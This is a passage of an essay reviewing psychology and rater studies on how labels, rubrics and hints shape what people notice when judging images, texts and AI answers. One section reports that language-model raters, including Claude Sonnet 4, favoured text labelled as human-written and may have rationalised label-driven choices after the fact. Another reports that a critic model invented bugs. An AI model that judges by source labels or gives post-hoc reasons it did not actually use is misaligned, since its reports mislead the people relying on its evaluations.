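| Grey photographs, the objects' usual colours | 3.75 | 3.67 | 3.47 |

Matching words never significantly raised sensitivity (d′) compared with noise. Mismatching words lowered it in the first two experiments. In the third experiment, people might hear "yellow" before seeing a grey banana. There, d′ was lower after mismatching words than after matching ones, but not significantly lower than after noise.

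This only partly replicates Lupyan and Ward (2013), who found both that matching words helped and that mismatching words hurt. One likely reason is that the task was too easy. People detected 95% of the photographs after noise, which left little room for a word to help. With the coloured discs, people did respond faster after matching words (1.80 seconds) than after noise (2.04 seconds).

The harm from mismatching words could also be smaller than it looks. In the first experiment, each person had 60 trials that paired a picture with a matching word but only 15 that paired one with a mismatching word. If the researchers used the usual correction for perfect scores, someone who detected every picture would have a d′ about 0.56 lower on the mismatching trials because there were fewer of them. The hit rate also fell from 95% to 89%, so the smaller number of trials can't explain the whole difference.

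A more basic problem with both this study and Lupyan and Spivey's comparison of right and wrong names is that the matching and mismatching conditions have to share one false-alarm rate, because a word can't match or mismatch a picture that isn't there. The difference in d′ between the conditions therefore depends entirely on hits. Someone who has heard "frog" and begins to make out what might be a dog could see it as clearly as ever but wait for more evidence before answering. Forder and colleagues accept that they can't rule out an effect on the decision.

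### Better vision or a better decision

Lupyan and Spivey explain their results with the label-feedback hypothesis. They propose that hearing "em" activates what a person knows about the shape of an M, and that higher brain areas then send signals back to visual areas, making anything shaped like an M easier to detect. The effect is brief. If it had lasted much longer than a trial, it would also have helped on the trials without a name, which were mixed in with the named ones.

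The rival account is that the name helps people decide what to make of the same visual evidence. This can raise d′ as well as shift the criterion. Suppose someone has to look for any of ten letters, as in these experiments. For each letter, she has some amount of evidence that it is there, and she answers "present" if the strongest of the ten exceeds her threshold. A letter that is really there raises the evidence for itself by 2 standard deviations. Random lines give her ten chances to be fooled, so she needs a high threshold, 2.27, to keep her false alarms at 11%. Her hit rate is then

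H = 1 − Φ(2.27 − 2) × Φ(2.27)⁹ ≈ 45%

and her measured d′ is 1.11. If she knows that the only possible letter is M, she can ignore the evidence for the other nine. She can then lower her threshold to 1.23 and still have 11% false alarms, but her hits rise to 78% and her d′ to 2. The letter looks exactly as faint as before.

On this account, though, a preview should help as much as a spoken name, because she learns which letter to look for from either one. Lupyan and Spivey make this argument themselves, and it is their best evidence against an effect on the decision. It isn't conclusive, because seeing a clear M might also make a faint M harder to detect a moment later, which could cancel out the benefit of knowing which letter to look for. They tested only two delays between the preview and the letter.

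Brain recordings give some support to the idea that hearing a word prepares people to see the shape of the thing it names. In *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations* (Noorman, Neville and Simanova, 2018), 20 Dutch speakers heard the name of a fruit or vegetable, saw a picture a second later, and had to say whether the two matched. When the word and picture didn't match, people took longer to say so if the two things had similar shapes, but sharing a category, such as both being fruits, made no difference. Similarity in shape affected brain responses from about 86 milliseconds after the picture appeared, while similarity in category had a significant effect only from about 460 milliseconds.

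An early response is hard to explain as a choice of what to report. It doesn't settle whether labels change what people see, because people had a full second to prepare for a particular shape, and Firestone and Scholl would treat such preparation as attention. But it suggests why the name of a visible thing, such as "banana", might work better than a rater's label like "harmful", which has no typical shape to look for.

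### After people have learned a category

Hearing a name affects perception briefly, but people who sort things into categories for a long time may come to perceive them differently. In *Influences of Categorization on Perceptual Discrimination*, Goldstone (1994) trained people to sort simple squares by features such as size or brightness, then asked them whether two squares were the same or different. People were better at telling squares apart (they had a higher d′) when the squares differed in a way that had mattered to the categories, an effect called acquired distinctiveness. Goldstone found only one case of acquired equivalence, in which things become harder to tell apart because the difference between them has not mattered.

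This is better evidence of a lasting change than an experiment in which a name precedes every picture, because people no longer had to sort anything when he tested them. But they may still have named the squares to themselves. Someone who thinks "that was an A and this is a B" can answer "different" without seeing the difference in size any more clearly.

If the effect applied to text, a rater who has sorted thousands of answers into "harmful" and "harmless" might become quicker to spot differences in dose and perhaps less alert to differences in clarity. However, judging squares is very different from judging answers to medical questions. A rater can already tell "4 grams" from "8 grams" and would benefit more from learning which doses are dangerous.

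### Human-written or AI-generated?

A source label such as "AI-generated" can change a rater's score for a text even if the text seems the same to her, and the change is not necessarily a mistake. For example, an apology copied from a chatbot may be worth less to her than the same words from a friend.

In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) tried to keep their question about the text itself. They took 30 passages from the English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They then asked 556 people which of two passages better matched the intended style, such as science fiction or Cockney. Each person saw five pairs.

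| Labels | How often people chose the AI passage |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Correct | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% |

People chose the same AI passages 13.7 percentage points more often when they believed a human had written them. The labels affected choices more than actual authorship did, since people who saw no labels chose the AI version only slightly more than half the time.

The labels differed in more than whether the author was human or AI. One was "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", and the other named Queneau and his translator, so people may have been deferring to a famous author or avoiding the colder word "generated". To test this, Haverals and Martin ran two replications. One set "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and the other used the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". The bias was about as large in both, but all the raters were language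 models. In the original experiment, language models had shown a bias of 34.3 points, about two and a half times the figure for people, so people may not react to the new labels in the same way.

It is also unclear which step of the judgement the labels affected. People gave no reasons for their choices, but the language models did, and their reasons appear to show that the labels changed how they weighed a feature. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the labels were correct and criticised the same words as excessive when the labels were swapped, so it had evidently noticed them both times. But the models wrote their reasons after choosing, so they may have been justifying a choice that the label had already determined.

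One exercise came close to having a deliberately planted flaw. It was a lipogram, a text that avoids a given letter, in this case "e". The human version had no "e"s, and GPT-4's had nine. Only 6 of 33 people chose GPT-4's version when it was labeled as Queneau's, against 12 of 31 when the label was correct. This is the reverse of the general pattern, and with so few people it could be chance, but there is no sign that the prestigious label made them forgive a mistake they could check. The language models, by contrast, chose the faulty version more than twice as often under the human label.

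People also decided faster with labels, taking about 90 seconds instead of 116. They may have read the passages less closely, which would change what they noticed, or spent less time on pairs that seemed evenly matched, which would not.

### Fiction with and without a penalty

In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), source labels had no reliable effect on ratings. People read one of two stories, each about 200 words. Claude wrote both, but the line above the story named Claude, a fictitious American writer called J. Taylor, or nobody. The researchers analysed ratings from the 254 people who remembered the author correctly and understood the story. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating across creativity, enjoyment, originality and willingness to recommend was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label.

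People clearly noticed the label, since their typical estimate of the time spent on the story was 148 minutes for J. Taylor and 6 minutes for Claude. So a label can greatly change what readers believe about how a text was written while hardly changing what they think of it.

The two experiments on writing conflict less than their headline results suggest. Todasco and Cesare had enough people to detect a medium effect but not a small one. Their figures give a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.64 points for the gap between the human and AI labels. The effect Haverals and Martin found, scaled to the spread of these ratings, would be about 0.4 points, which is well inside that interval. The tasks also differed. People who have to choose between texts labelled "human" and "AI" can use the labels to break a tie, whereas people rating a single story have no tie to break and can give it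 the same score under either label.

The average may also hide differences between people. Those with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story labeled as written by AI than one labeled as written by a human, but this gap disappeared among people with a high opinion of AI. Of the original 300 participants, 43 failed the question about who the author was. Leaving them out makes sense for studying the effect of a label that people remember, but if a developer puts a label above every answer, some raters will overlook it.

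People who thought the story had taken longer to write also enjoyed it more. Todasco and Cesare suggest that readers use effort as a clue to quality, but people who liked the story may instead have assumed that somebody had worked hard on it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was made by a human or an AI. People were 22.1 points more likely to think a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, and this was equally true of pictures made by AI.

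This link doesn't show which belief came first, because people named their favourite after judging all the pictures. In a second dataset, on poems, people rated each poem before guessing its author, and they were again more likely to think a human had written the poems they rated higher. Raters who see no source label may therefore guess the source themselves, and their guess may partly reflect how much they already like the answer.

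### Before the first taste and after it

The test of giving raters a hint before or after they read has a precedent in a beer study, *Try It, You'll Like It* (Lee, Frederick and Ariely, 2006). Pub customers tasted a regular beer and the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned before tasting, and a third learned after tasting but before saying which beer they preferred.

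Learning about the vinegar significantly reduced people's preference for the vinegar beer only when they heard before tasting. If people simply counted vinegar as a point against a beer, the timing should not have mattered. Lee and colleagues concluded that the expectation had changed the experience itself.

People who learned about the vinegar before tasting and people who learned afterwards may have tasted the same thing but weighed it differently. Someone who has just tasted two beers has probably already decided which one she likes, even if nobody has asked her yet, and may not bother to reconsider. Someone who knows about the vinegar from the start could treat a slight sourness as a fault while she is making up her mind. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people simply marked the beer down after tasting it, but weaker evidence that knowing about the vinegar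 changed how it tasted.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, used text to run something like the half of this experiment where the label came late. They had 261 people in Japan read letters, news reports, stories and other short pieces, and rate the author of each. The researchers then told them that an AI had produced or edited some percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%, and had them rate the author again. In fact, AI had written all of it. The higher the stated percentage, the more people lowered their ratings of the author's trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability, and the less they wanted to deal with the author in future. Ratings of trustworthiness, caring and likability fell most for personal messages, such as a letter of thanks.

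People had already read the text when they got the news, so it can't have affected their first reading. Unlike in the beer experiment, information that arrives late can clearly change ratings. But these readers were judging the author, whereas the people in the pub were judging the drink. A reader may reasonably hold it against someone that they let an AI write a letter to a friend in hospital, even if no sentence in the letter seems worse than before.

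Some readers blamed the writing itself. Of 929 explanations, 132 mentioned awkward or mechanical style, and one person complained of "too many unnatural expressions". These readers may have noticed such expressions the first time and thought little of them, or they may have gone back and found them, because the text stayed on the screen with the supposed AI sentences highlighted. They may also have been looking for a reason to justify the lower score. Asking people the same questions again straight after giving them new information also encourages them to change their answers. Readers who were told that no AI had been involved had also received a kind of label, and some of them raised their ratings because of it.

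A researcher could separate these explanations by asking about the quality of the writing and comparing the effect of a label shown before reading with that of one shown after the text has been removed. Neither this experiment nor the two on literary writing did this.

### Faces, labels and brain waves

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure a source label's effect while people are looking at an image. First, 169 people rated how AI-made each of 320 generated faces looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. The team selected the 82 faces that people most consistently recognised as AI-made, with an average rating of 78. In the main experiment, 30 people looked at 240 faces, half from an image generator and half real photographs. Each face either had no label or was labelled "Made with AI"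 or "Made by a human" in its bottom-right corner, and the label could be right or wrong. People saw each face for four seconds, then rated how likely it was to come from AI.

Electrodes on the scalp recorded three waves of brain activity. The N2, which occurs 200 to 350 milliseconds after the image appears, tends to be larger when something is unexpected or important. The P3, at 300 to 500 milliseconds, is associated with revising an interpretation. The late positive potential, at 400 to 800 milliseconds, is associated with emotional engagement. An eye tracker recorded where people looked.

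| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI faces against real ones, all three waves | No clear difference |
| N2, correct label against no label | 0.19 microvolts larger (95% interval −0.03 to 0.40) |
| P3, wrong label against no label | 0.17 microvolts larger (95% interval −0.02 to 0.36) |
| Late positive potential, any label | No clear difference |
| Number of fixations | About 4% higher with a label, for AI faces only |
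| Length of each fixation | About 5% shorter with a label |
| Time to first fixation | No clear difference |

Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that people first register the label and then reconsider the face if the two conflict. In their view, the label changes how people evaluate the face, not how they perceive it. Their evidence is too weak to support either step. The intervals for both brain-wave effects include zero. In their analysis, each effect has about a 96% probability of being in the stated direction, which corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.09.

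The analysis also compares correct and incorrect labels only with no label, not with each other. To establish that a conflict matters, the researchers would need to show that the P3 is larger after an incorrect label than after a correct one. Even if one kind of label differs more convincingly from no label than the other does, the difference between the two kinds could still be due to chance.

The label added a white box with words to the screen, and the N2 might have grown because people had something extra to look at, whatever the words meant. The extra fixations may have the same cause, because the team counted fixations anywhere in the image, including on the label in the corner. Glances at the label don't by themselves explain why only AI faces drew extra fixations. But the real photographs were wider than the AI images, according to the region sizes the paper gives, so a label in the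 corner would have been further from the face, and people may have looked at it less. A box with meaningless words in the same place would have been a better control than no box.

The timing is also hard to reconcile with a conflict between label and face. The label was about 7 degrees from the centre of the image, and the researchers say people had to move their eyes to read it. Starting such a movement usually takes about a fifth of a second. People would then have had to read the words and compare them with the face before the P3 window closed at half a second, which is barely possible. It would be easier if they knew which label was coming, but the paper describes the order of trials as fully random in one place and as a balanced sequence of conditions in another, so it isn't clear whether they could have known.

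The N170, a brain response that faces produce and other objects don't, occurs about 170 milliseconds after a face appears and is a natural place to start when testing whether labels change how a face looks. Mitrevska and colleagues did not measure it because AI faces and real ones are both faces. That is reasonable if the question is whether people recognise a face as a face, but they can't rule out an early effect of labels. They cite an experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues in which people saw real photographs and were told that some were AI-generated. Believing that a smile was AI-generated reduced early brain responses to it.

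The late result also doesn't show that labels have no effect on emotions. The late positive potential didn't change with the labels, but the team had filtered out activity slower than one cycle per second, which can weaken a slow wave like this one.

The researchers selected AI faces because people could tell they were AI-made, yet the paper presents its images as ones whose origin observers can't tell, which would make the label their only clue. The main experiment used 120 AI faces, although only 82 had passed the selection. On average, 84% of raters had scored the selected faces above 70 for looking AI-made. Someone who sees "Made by a human" on such a face may well notice that the label is wrong rather than be misled by it.

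This also affects how to interpret the lack of a difference between AI and real faces. If people could recognise the AI faces but their brain waves were no different, the three measures are probably poor at detecting what people see in a face, and so are also a poor test of what a label does. The ratings after each face would show whether people believed the labels, but the published results cover only the EEG and the eye movements.

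### From a glimpse to a long answer

The experiments with letters and hidden pictures made seeing difficult by using a dim image or a flickering mask. A name could reduce people's uncertainty by telling them what shape to expect. When a rater reads a long answer, hardly any of her uncertainty comes from difficulty seeing the text, so help recognising shapes would make little difference.

The rival account, that a name helps people decide, applies better to rating AI answers. In the example with ten letters, a person did better because she had fewer things to look for. A label as specific as "wrong dose" might help a rater in a similar way, but "harmful advice" covers many more problems, such as an overdose in one answer and a missing warning in the next. Mismatched words could also harm rating, if a rater who expects a wrong dose is slower to see that an answer recommends two drugs that people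 shouldn't combine. Nobody can infer the size of either effect on raters from experiments in which people detected pictures within a few seconds.

The experiments on source labels are closer to a rater's work, because three of them used text that people could read at their own pace. But the researchers asked about style, enjoyment and the author's character, and apart from the lipogram, there was no error for readers to find. To test how the label "written by a doctor" affects raters, a developer could attach it to a random half of a set of answers, some of which contain a wrong dose, and compare hits and false alarms with and without the label. Asking raters what dose they read would help show whether those who missed the error read carelessly or trusted the doctor.

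## Does being told what to look for change what raters notice?

A name can prepare someone to see a particular shape, but raters are more often told to look for a kind of problem. Psychologists have tested such instructions by asking one group to count how often black shapes bounce off the edges of a screen and another group to count the bounces of white shapes. At some point, an unmentioned grey shape drifts across. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reports that people counting black shapes noticed a dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, while people counting white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. Both groups watched the same kind of display, so the difference came from the instruction.

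The instruction to count helped people notice things that resembled what they were counting and made them more likely to miss things that didn't. A rubric could have both effects on a rater. Most of the evidence on people who read complicated material for a living comes from medicine, especially radiology.

### Missing what is in plain view

Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something fully visible but unexpected while focusing on something else. For example, about half of the people who count passes in a basketball video miss a person in a gorilla suit.

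Hults and colleagues set three conditions for a fair test of whether people notice an object. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without noticing it, and the researchers must either ask directly whether they saw it or record an action that clearly shows they did. Once people know that something else might turn up, they keep some attention free for it, and the test becomes one of divided attention. Raters whose instructions end with "note any other problems" are dividing their attention in this way.

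Hiring sharper raters may not help catch unexpected flaws. Hults and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 74 samples in which standard measures of cognitive ability were weak predictors of who noticed an unexpected object. Conscientiousness did predict misses among airport baggage screeners, but the screeners knew what they were looking for.

Some people counted as blind to an object may have seen it without saying so. In one experiment that Hults and colleagues review, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head that contained a stray screw. Only 4 of 32 said they had noticed anything unusual, but 8 said they had noticed a screw when the researchers asked about one. The more specific question may have reminded them of the screw, or led a few to say they had seen it when they hadn't. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) found that people who denied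 noticing an object could still guess its features better than chance. They were also biased towards answering no, so part of what looks like blindness is a strict criterion for reporting.

### A gorilla in the lung and a mass in the breast

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013), 24 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, which are small, round and white. The last case contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 did not report it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

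Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, add that the radiologists who missed the gorilla spent nearly 6 seconds on the slices that contained it, but looked directly at the gorilla for only about a third of a second on average. They conclude that in most cases the radiologists' eyes landed on the gorilla without their noticing that it was strange. The gorilla was easy to see in control tests. But Drew and colleagues did not give other radiologists the same scans with a broader instruction, so the experiment can't show how much searching for nodules contributed to the misses. Wu and Wolfe also accept several radiologists' complaint that gorillas, unlike cancers, don't occur in lungs.

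*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and Auffermann, 2021) varied what radiologists were told to look for, using abnormalities that matter to patients. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. In a follow-up, 30 radiologists searched for a broader range of abnormalities. The table also includes an older study of brain scans, described by Hults and colleagues, in which radiologists either read the scans routinely or looked for one particular kind of lesion.

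| Abnormality | Found without being told of it | Found when told to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast mass | 34% | 97% |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 70% | 90% |
| Brain lesions | 39 of 60 patients | 55.5 of 60 patients (average of two readers) |

The figures measure only hits. All 60 patients in the brain study had lesions, so the study couldn't measure false alarms in healthy patients. If routine readers would have reported lesions in 5% of healthy patients, a lower threshold for reporting a lesion could alone explain the rise in hits, provided it also raised the false alarm rate to about 28%.

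The same argument doesn't work for the breast mass. Suppose radiologists looking for nodules would wrongly report a breast mass in 1% of normal scans. To raise their hit rate from 34% to 97% only by lowering their threshold, they would have to report a mass in nearly half of normal scans, which is hard to believe. The broader instruction almost certainly made them better at telling scans with a mass from scans without one. The two groups took part in separate studies and may have differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

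Telling people where to look doesn't always change what they detect. In another experiment from the review, radiologists read abdominal scans after hearing that the patients would donate either a liver or a kidney. They searched the organ to be donated more thoroughly but found no more abnormalities in it than in the other one. On average they detected 44% of the abnormalities. Hults and colleagues point out that radiologists routinely watch for incidental findings, so the participants may have kept checking the other organ. With only 18 and 19 people in the two groups, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

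### When expertise makes it worse

Experts might have attention to spare because their main task is easier for them, but they have also learned what to ignore. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, tested this with 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices, who decided whether pairs of prints matched. In the last pair, one print contained the outline of a gorilla. For half of each group, the gorilla was small and near the edge of the print, and for the other half, it spanned nearly the whole print and looked like thickened ridges.

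| Gorilla | Analysts who noticed it | Novices who noticed it |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The difference for the large gorilla was significant, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair (108 seconds against 55). Analysts learn to disregard ridge thickness because it varies with how hard a finger presses and doesn't help identify whose finger it was. The analysts also got 93% of their matches right, against 69% for the novices.

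These counts include people who mentioned the gorilla only after one to three follow-up questions. Neither difference was significant when counting only people who mentioned it during the comparison. The analysts were also twice as old on average, though Robson and Tangen argue that age should have had the same effect on both gorillas. In the lung-scan experiment, by contrast, four of the 24 radiologists noticed the gorilla and none of the 25 untrained people did. Whether experts notice the gorilla seems to depend on whether they were trained to treat that part of the image as useful or as noise.

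A doctor rating health answers might therefore notice a wrong dose faster than a layperson would, but also be more likely to skip a passage that looks like a standard disclaimer. Neither effect follows directly from the fingerprint findings.

### Guidance that takes attention away

Better guidance for one task can also make people worse at noticing other things. In the experiment with the stray screw, some of the surgeons saw outlines of nearby arteries and nerves drawn over the camera's view. They steered more accurately than those with a plain view, but only 1 of 15 noticed either the screw or a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of 17 in the other group.

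A later experiment suggests that the outlines may not be the cause. Surgeons and trainees watched a video of an operation in which a swab lay near the edge of the picture. Outlines made no real difference to whether they saw it. But only 3 of the 39 who had to count the movements of two instruments noticed the swab, compared with 16 of the 34 who simply watched. About nine in ten noticed a suture in the centre, whether or not they were counting.

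A rater who has to fill in fifteen boxes is in some ways like the surgeons who were counting. If the comparison holds, a long rubric could make her miss some flaws that it doesn't list, particularly in parts of the answer that no box covers. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of boxes while keeping the flaws the same.

### A stray sentence in a medical report

Of the medical experiments, *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021) is the closest to rating text, because the physicians read words instead of scans. Ninety physicians had three minutes for each of four radiology reports. They listed the abnormalities, judged how serious they were and suggested what to do next. In one report, the researchers had inserted an out-of-place sentence between two sentences about bones.

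For 46 of the physicians, the sentence came from a normal eye examination: "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light." For the other 44, it was a line from *Doctor Who*: "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead." Of the physicians given the eye examination sentence, 21.7% reported it, compared with 75.0% of those given the *Doctor Who* line. Overall, 47.8% reported their sentence. Senior physicians reported theirs more often than residents (60.7% against 43.3%), but the difference could be due to chance.

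Kates and colleagues never directly asked the physicians whether they had noticed the sentence, so the figures don't separate those who missed it from those who noticed it but didn't report it. This matters more for the sentence about a normal eye examination than for the other one, because a physician who noticed it had little reason to list it as an abnormality. Some may have taken it for a clerical error and moved on. The gap in noticing could therefore be much smaller than the gap in reports.

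Still, a quarter of the physicians did not report a death threat from a science-fiction programme in the middle of a description of a spine. People who had helped to test the materials readily found the inserted text once the researchers asked them to look for it. The wrong dose in the paracetamol answer is much more like the eye examination than the death threat, because it is a figure in grams where readers expect one, and its style does not make it stand out.

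### Reading with the patient's history

Radiologists usually know why a doctor ordered a scan, such as that the patient has been coughing and losing weight. This history is like a hint from a specialist to a rater, so comparing readings made with and without it shows whether such hints help.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) summarises one such comparison, published by Tudor and colleagues in 1997. Five experienced radiologists read a mix of normal and abnormal X-rays without any clinical information, then read them again five months later with it. Their average accuracy rose from 77% to 80%. Sensitivity (the hit rate) and specificity (the share of normal cases correctly called normal) both improved modestly, so the radiologists caught more of the abnormal cases and raised fewer false alarms.

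A uniform change in criterion can't produce that pattern. If the radiologists were equally accurate on normal and abnormal films, their d′ rose from about 1.48 to 1.68. The history therefore improved their judgements slightly.

The history might have raised radiologists' accuracy without helping them see anything more in the X-rays, because it is itself evidence about whether a patient is ill. Suppose half the patients are ill, and the history points the right way for 70% of the ill patients and 70% of the healthy ones. A radiologist could then accept weaker signs on the film when the history is worrying and require stronger ones when it isn't. Under the simple form of signal detection theory, choosing those thresholds well would raise her accuracy from 77% to 80%, the whole observed gain, even if each film looked the same as before.

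Every radiologist first read the films without the history, so practice or a faint memory of the films could have helped the second time. The study also had only five readers. A version for AI ratings could give the same hint, such as "check the daily total", with every answer, so that the hint carries no information about which answers are wrong. A rise in d′ would then have to come from how raters read or judged the answers.

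### Why the second error is easier to miss

Radiologists who find one abnormality are less likely to report another. They call this satisfaction of search, after an early theory that finding something satisfies them and they stop looking. In a classification of 1,269 radiology errors that Brady describes, it accounted for 22%. The only larger category, at 42%, was errors in which the radiologist simply did not report a visible abnormality.

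The original theory that readers stop too soon seems to be wrong, or at least far from complete. Eye tracking lets researchers sort misses into three kinds. In a search error, the reader's eyes never reach the abnormality. In a recognition error, they rest on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, they dwell on it or return to it, but the reader still doesn't report it. If the theory were right, most missed second findings would be search errors. Wu and Wolfe report that in one study of chest X-rays, very few were, while about 35% were recognition errors and 58% were decision errors.

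The mix of errors differs in other tasks. In some abdominal examinations, readers did fail to look in the right place. When ordinary people searched for faint Ts among Ls, search errors were the most common kind, at 37.8%. The researchers attributed another 24.3% to the first target taking up working memory that people needed to find the second. There is probably no single explanation. People may stop searching early in one task, run short of working memory in another, and in a third look at the second abnormality for some time but decide it is normal.

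Search and recognition errors are failures to notice, while decision errors are probably closer to failures of weighting or reporting. People who sort errors afterwards can easily miss this distinction. Brady gives the usual estimate that 60% to 80% of radiology errors are perceptual, meaning that the radiologist failed to identify something visible in retrospect. But when Kundel and colleagues tracked the eyes of clinicians searching for lung nodules, about 45% of the misses were decision errors. Some errors recorded as perceptual may therefore be cases in which the radiologist looked at the spot for a long time and dismissed it.

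Raters of AI answers have an additional reason to stop looking after they find one flaw. A radiologist has to report every important finding, but a rater choosing between two answers may need only one flaw to decide. If she finds that answer A omits a warning about other medicines, she can choose B without noticing that A also recommends an overdose. Her choice would be correct, but any explanation she gave for it would leave out the more dangerous error. This is an inference from the task. An experiment could test it by planting a flaw in an answer, either alone or with a second flaw, and comparing how often raters report the first one in each case.

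*Why we still miss breast cancers*, a review of mammography, recommends checklists and structured report templates to guard against lapses of attention. A template makes readers return to the image for the next item after finding something. The advice is sensible, but the review doesn't test whether following it reduces the number of missed cancers.

### Errors in a confident tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the best evidence on errors that raters miss when they give feedback on AI output. The models it used are now several generations old, but the study was about the raters.

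One group of crowdworkers scored model outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group answered yes-or-no questions about ten kinds of error, including "Is the response factually incorrect". Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall scores most, while factual errors lowered them much less. Because different people did the two tasks, it is unclear whether the scorers missed the errors that the second group found or noticed them and gave them little weight.

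Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone of the answers by telling the models to be either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. The crowdworkers who rated the answers did not see these instructions. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers also checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive answers than for cautious ones.

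The instructions told these crowdworkers to judge factual accuracy regardless of what the user's request said, but tone still affected their judgments. Naming the criterion may have weakened that effect, but the experiment can't show by how much because it had no group that looked for errors without being asked about accuracy.

The published comparison is between reported error rates, and many combinations of hits and false alarms give the same rate. Suppose 30% of the assertive answers contain an error but raters report one in only 18%. They might catch 40% of the real errors and raise false alarms on 9% of the sound answers, for a d′ of about 1.1. Or they might catch 26% and raise false alarms on 15%, for a d′ of about 0.4. In the first case, a confident tone could have just made raters demand more evidence before reporting an error, while in the second they would be much worse at telling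 flawed answers from sound ones.

One detail suggests the criterion played some part. Crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Some raters may have taken hesitation as a sign of error and reported mistakes that weren't there, though they may also have caught more of the real ones.

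One kind of flaw also affected how often raters reported others. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer that a model had written for a different request. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported factual errors and self-contradictions more often, even though neither depends on the request. The researchers suspect a halo effect, in which raters' first impressions influenced their specific judgements.

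### Letting a model point to the flaw

Developers can also direct a rater's attention by showing her a critique of the answer she is rating. Two OpenAI studies tested this with earlier models. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including both naturally occurring flaws and flaws in summaries that people had written to mislead.

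An increase in flaws found shows that people catch more real problems, but it leaves open whether they would also accept a plausible complaint about a sound summary. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) addressed this more directly, using computer code. Contractors had deliberately inserted bugs into part of the test set. The critic model caught more bugs than people paid to review the code, but it also invented some. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

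The people evidently rejected some of the model's criticisms. But the comparison was with the model working alone, so it doesn't show that people raise fewer false alarms with critiques than without them. A developer would need to know whether they do before giving critiques to every rater.

A critique points to a passage and claims that it is wrong, but raters can also get help that makes no such claim, such as search results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied raters who judged whether individual sentences were accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed. They could search online, and some also had an AI fact-checking assistant. The assistant made raters more accurate, but they relied too much on its labels, explanations and confidence. They used search results and evidence more appropriately.

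The researchers had reference labels for the sentences, so they could separate hits from false alarms. The design also gives raters something to check facts against, which an instruction to check facts does not. However, the raters worked on one preselected sentence at a time, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an assistant helps people find the one wrong sentence in a long answer.

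### Two rubrics for the paracetamol answer

None of these experiments put deliberate errors in AI answers and compared raters whose rubric mentioned accuracy with raters whose rubric didn't, so what follows is inference.

Suppose one developer's rubric names factual accuracy and another's names only tone and completeness. Both sets of raters read an answer that is warm and thorough but gives too high a dose. To catch the error, a rater has to notice the dose and know, or find out, that it is too high. Say that 40% of the raters who notice the dose realise it is wrong. If half of all raters notice it without a rubric, 20% catch the error. If the accuracy rubric raises the share who notice it to 90%, 36% catch the error, and if the other rubric lowers that share to 25%, 10% do.

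These invented numbers illustrate a real limit. The breast mass was obvious to radiologists once they looked for it, because they knew what one looks like. Many crowdworkers don't have that knowledge about doses, so an instruction that only directs attention can't raise the catch rate above 40% in this example. The accuracy rubric might do better if it also prompted raters to look up the dose limit, but Anthropic's experience with dead links suggests that many wouldn't. Answer A's assured tone would also make them less likely to catch the error.

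The rubric on tone and completeness could hide the error in a less obvious way. A rater checking for completeness may look for a daily limit, find one and tick the box. Like the radiologists whose eyes rested on the gorilla, she would have looked at the error and missed it. She would have been checking whether the answer gives a limit, and "8 grams" satisfies that as well as "4 grams" does.

She would probably do better than the radiologists with the gorilla, since people know that chatbots make mistakes and a wrong dose is less surprising than a gorilla. The second developer could also add a line asking for "any other serious problem". But that category is even broader than those in a laboratory task Wu and Wolfe describe, in which people looked for three specific pictures and, at the same time, for anything from three broad categories, such as animals or fruit. They found the specific pictures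 easily but missed more than 30% of the items from the broad categories, although they knew they were looking for them.

A more specific instruction, such as "Write down the daily limit the answer gives, and the limit on the packet", would both direct the rater's attention to the number and give her the fact she needs to judge it. But it would work only for answers about doses, and a developer would think to include it only if they already suspected that the model makes mistakes about doses.

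## Does an expert's verdict change what raters see?

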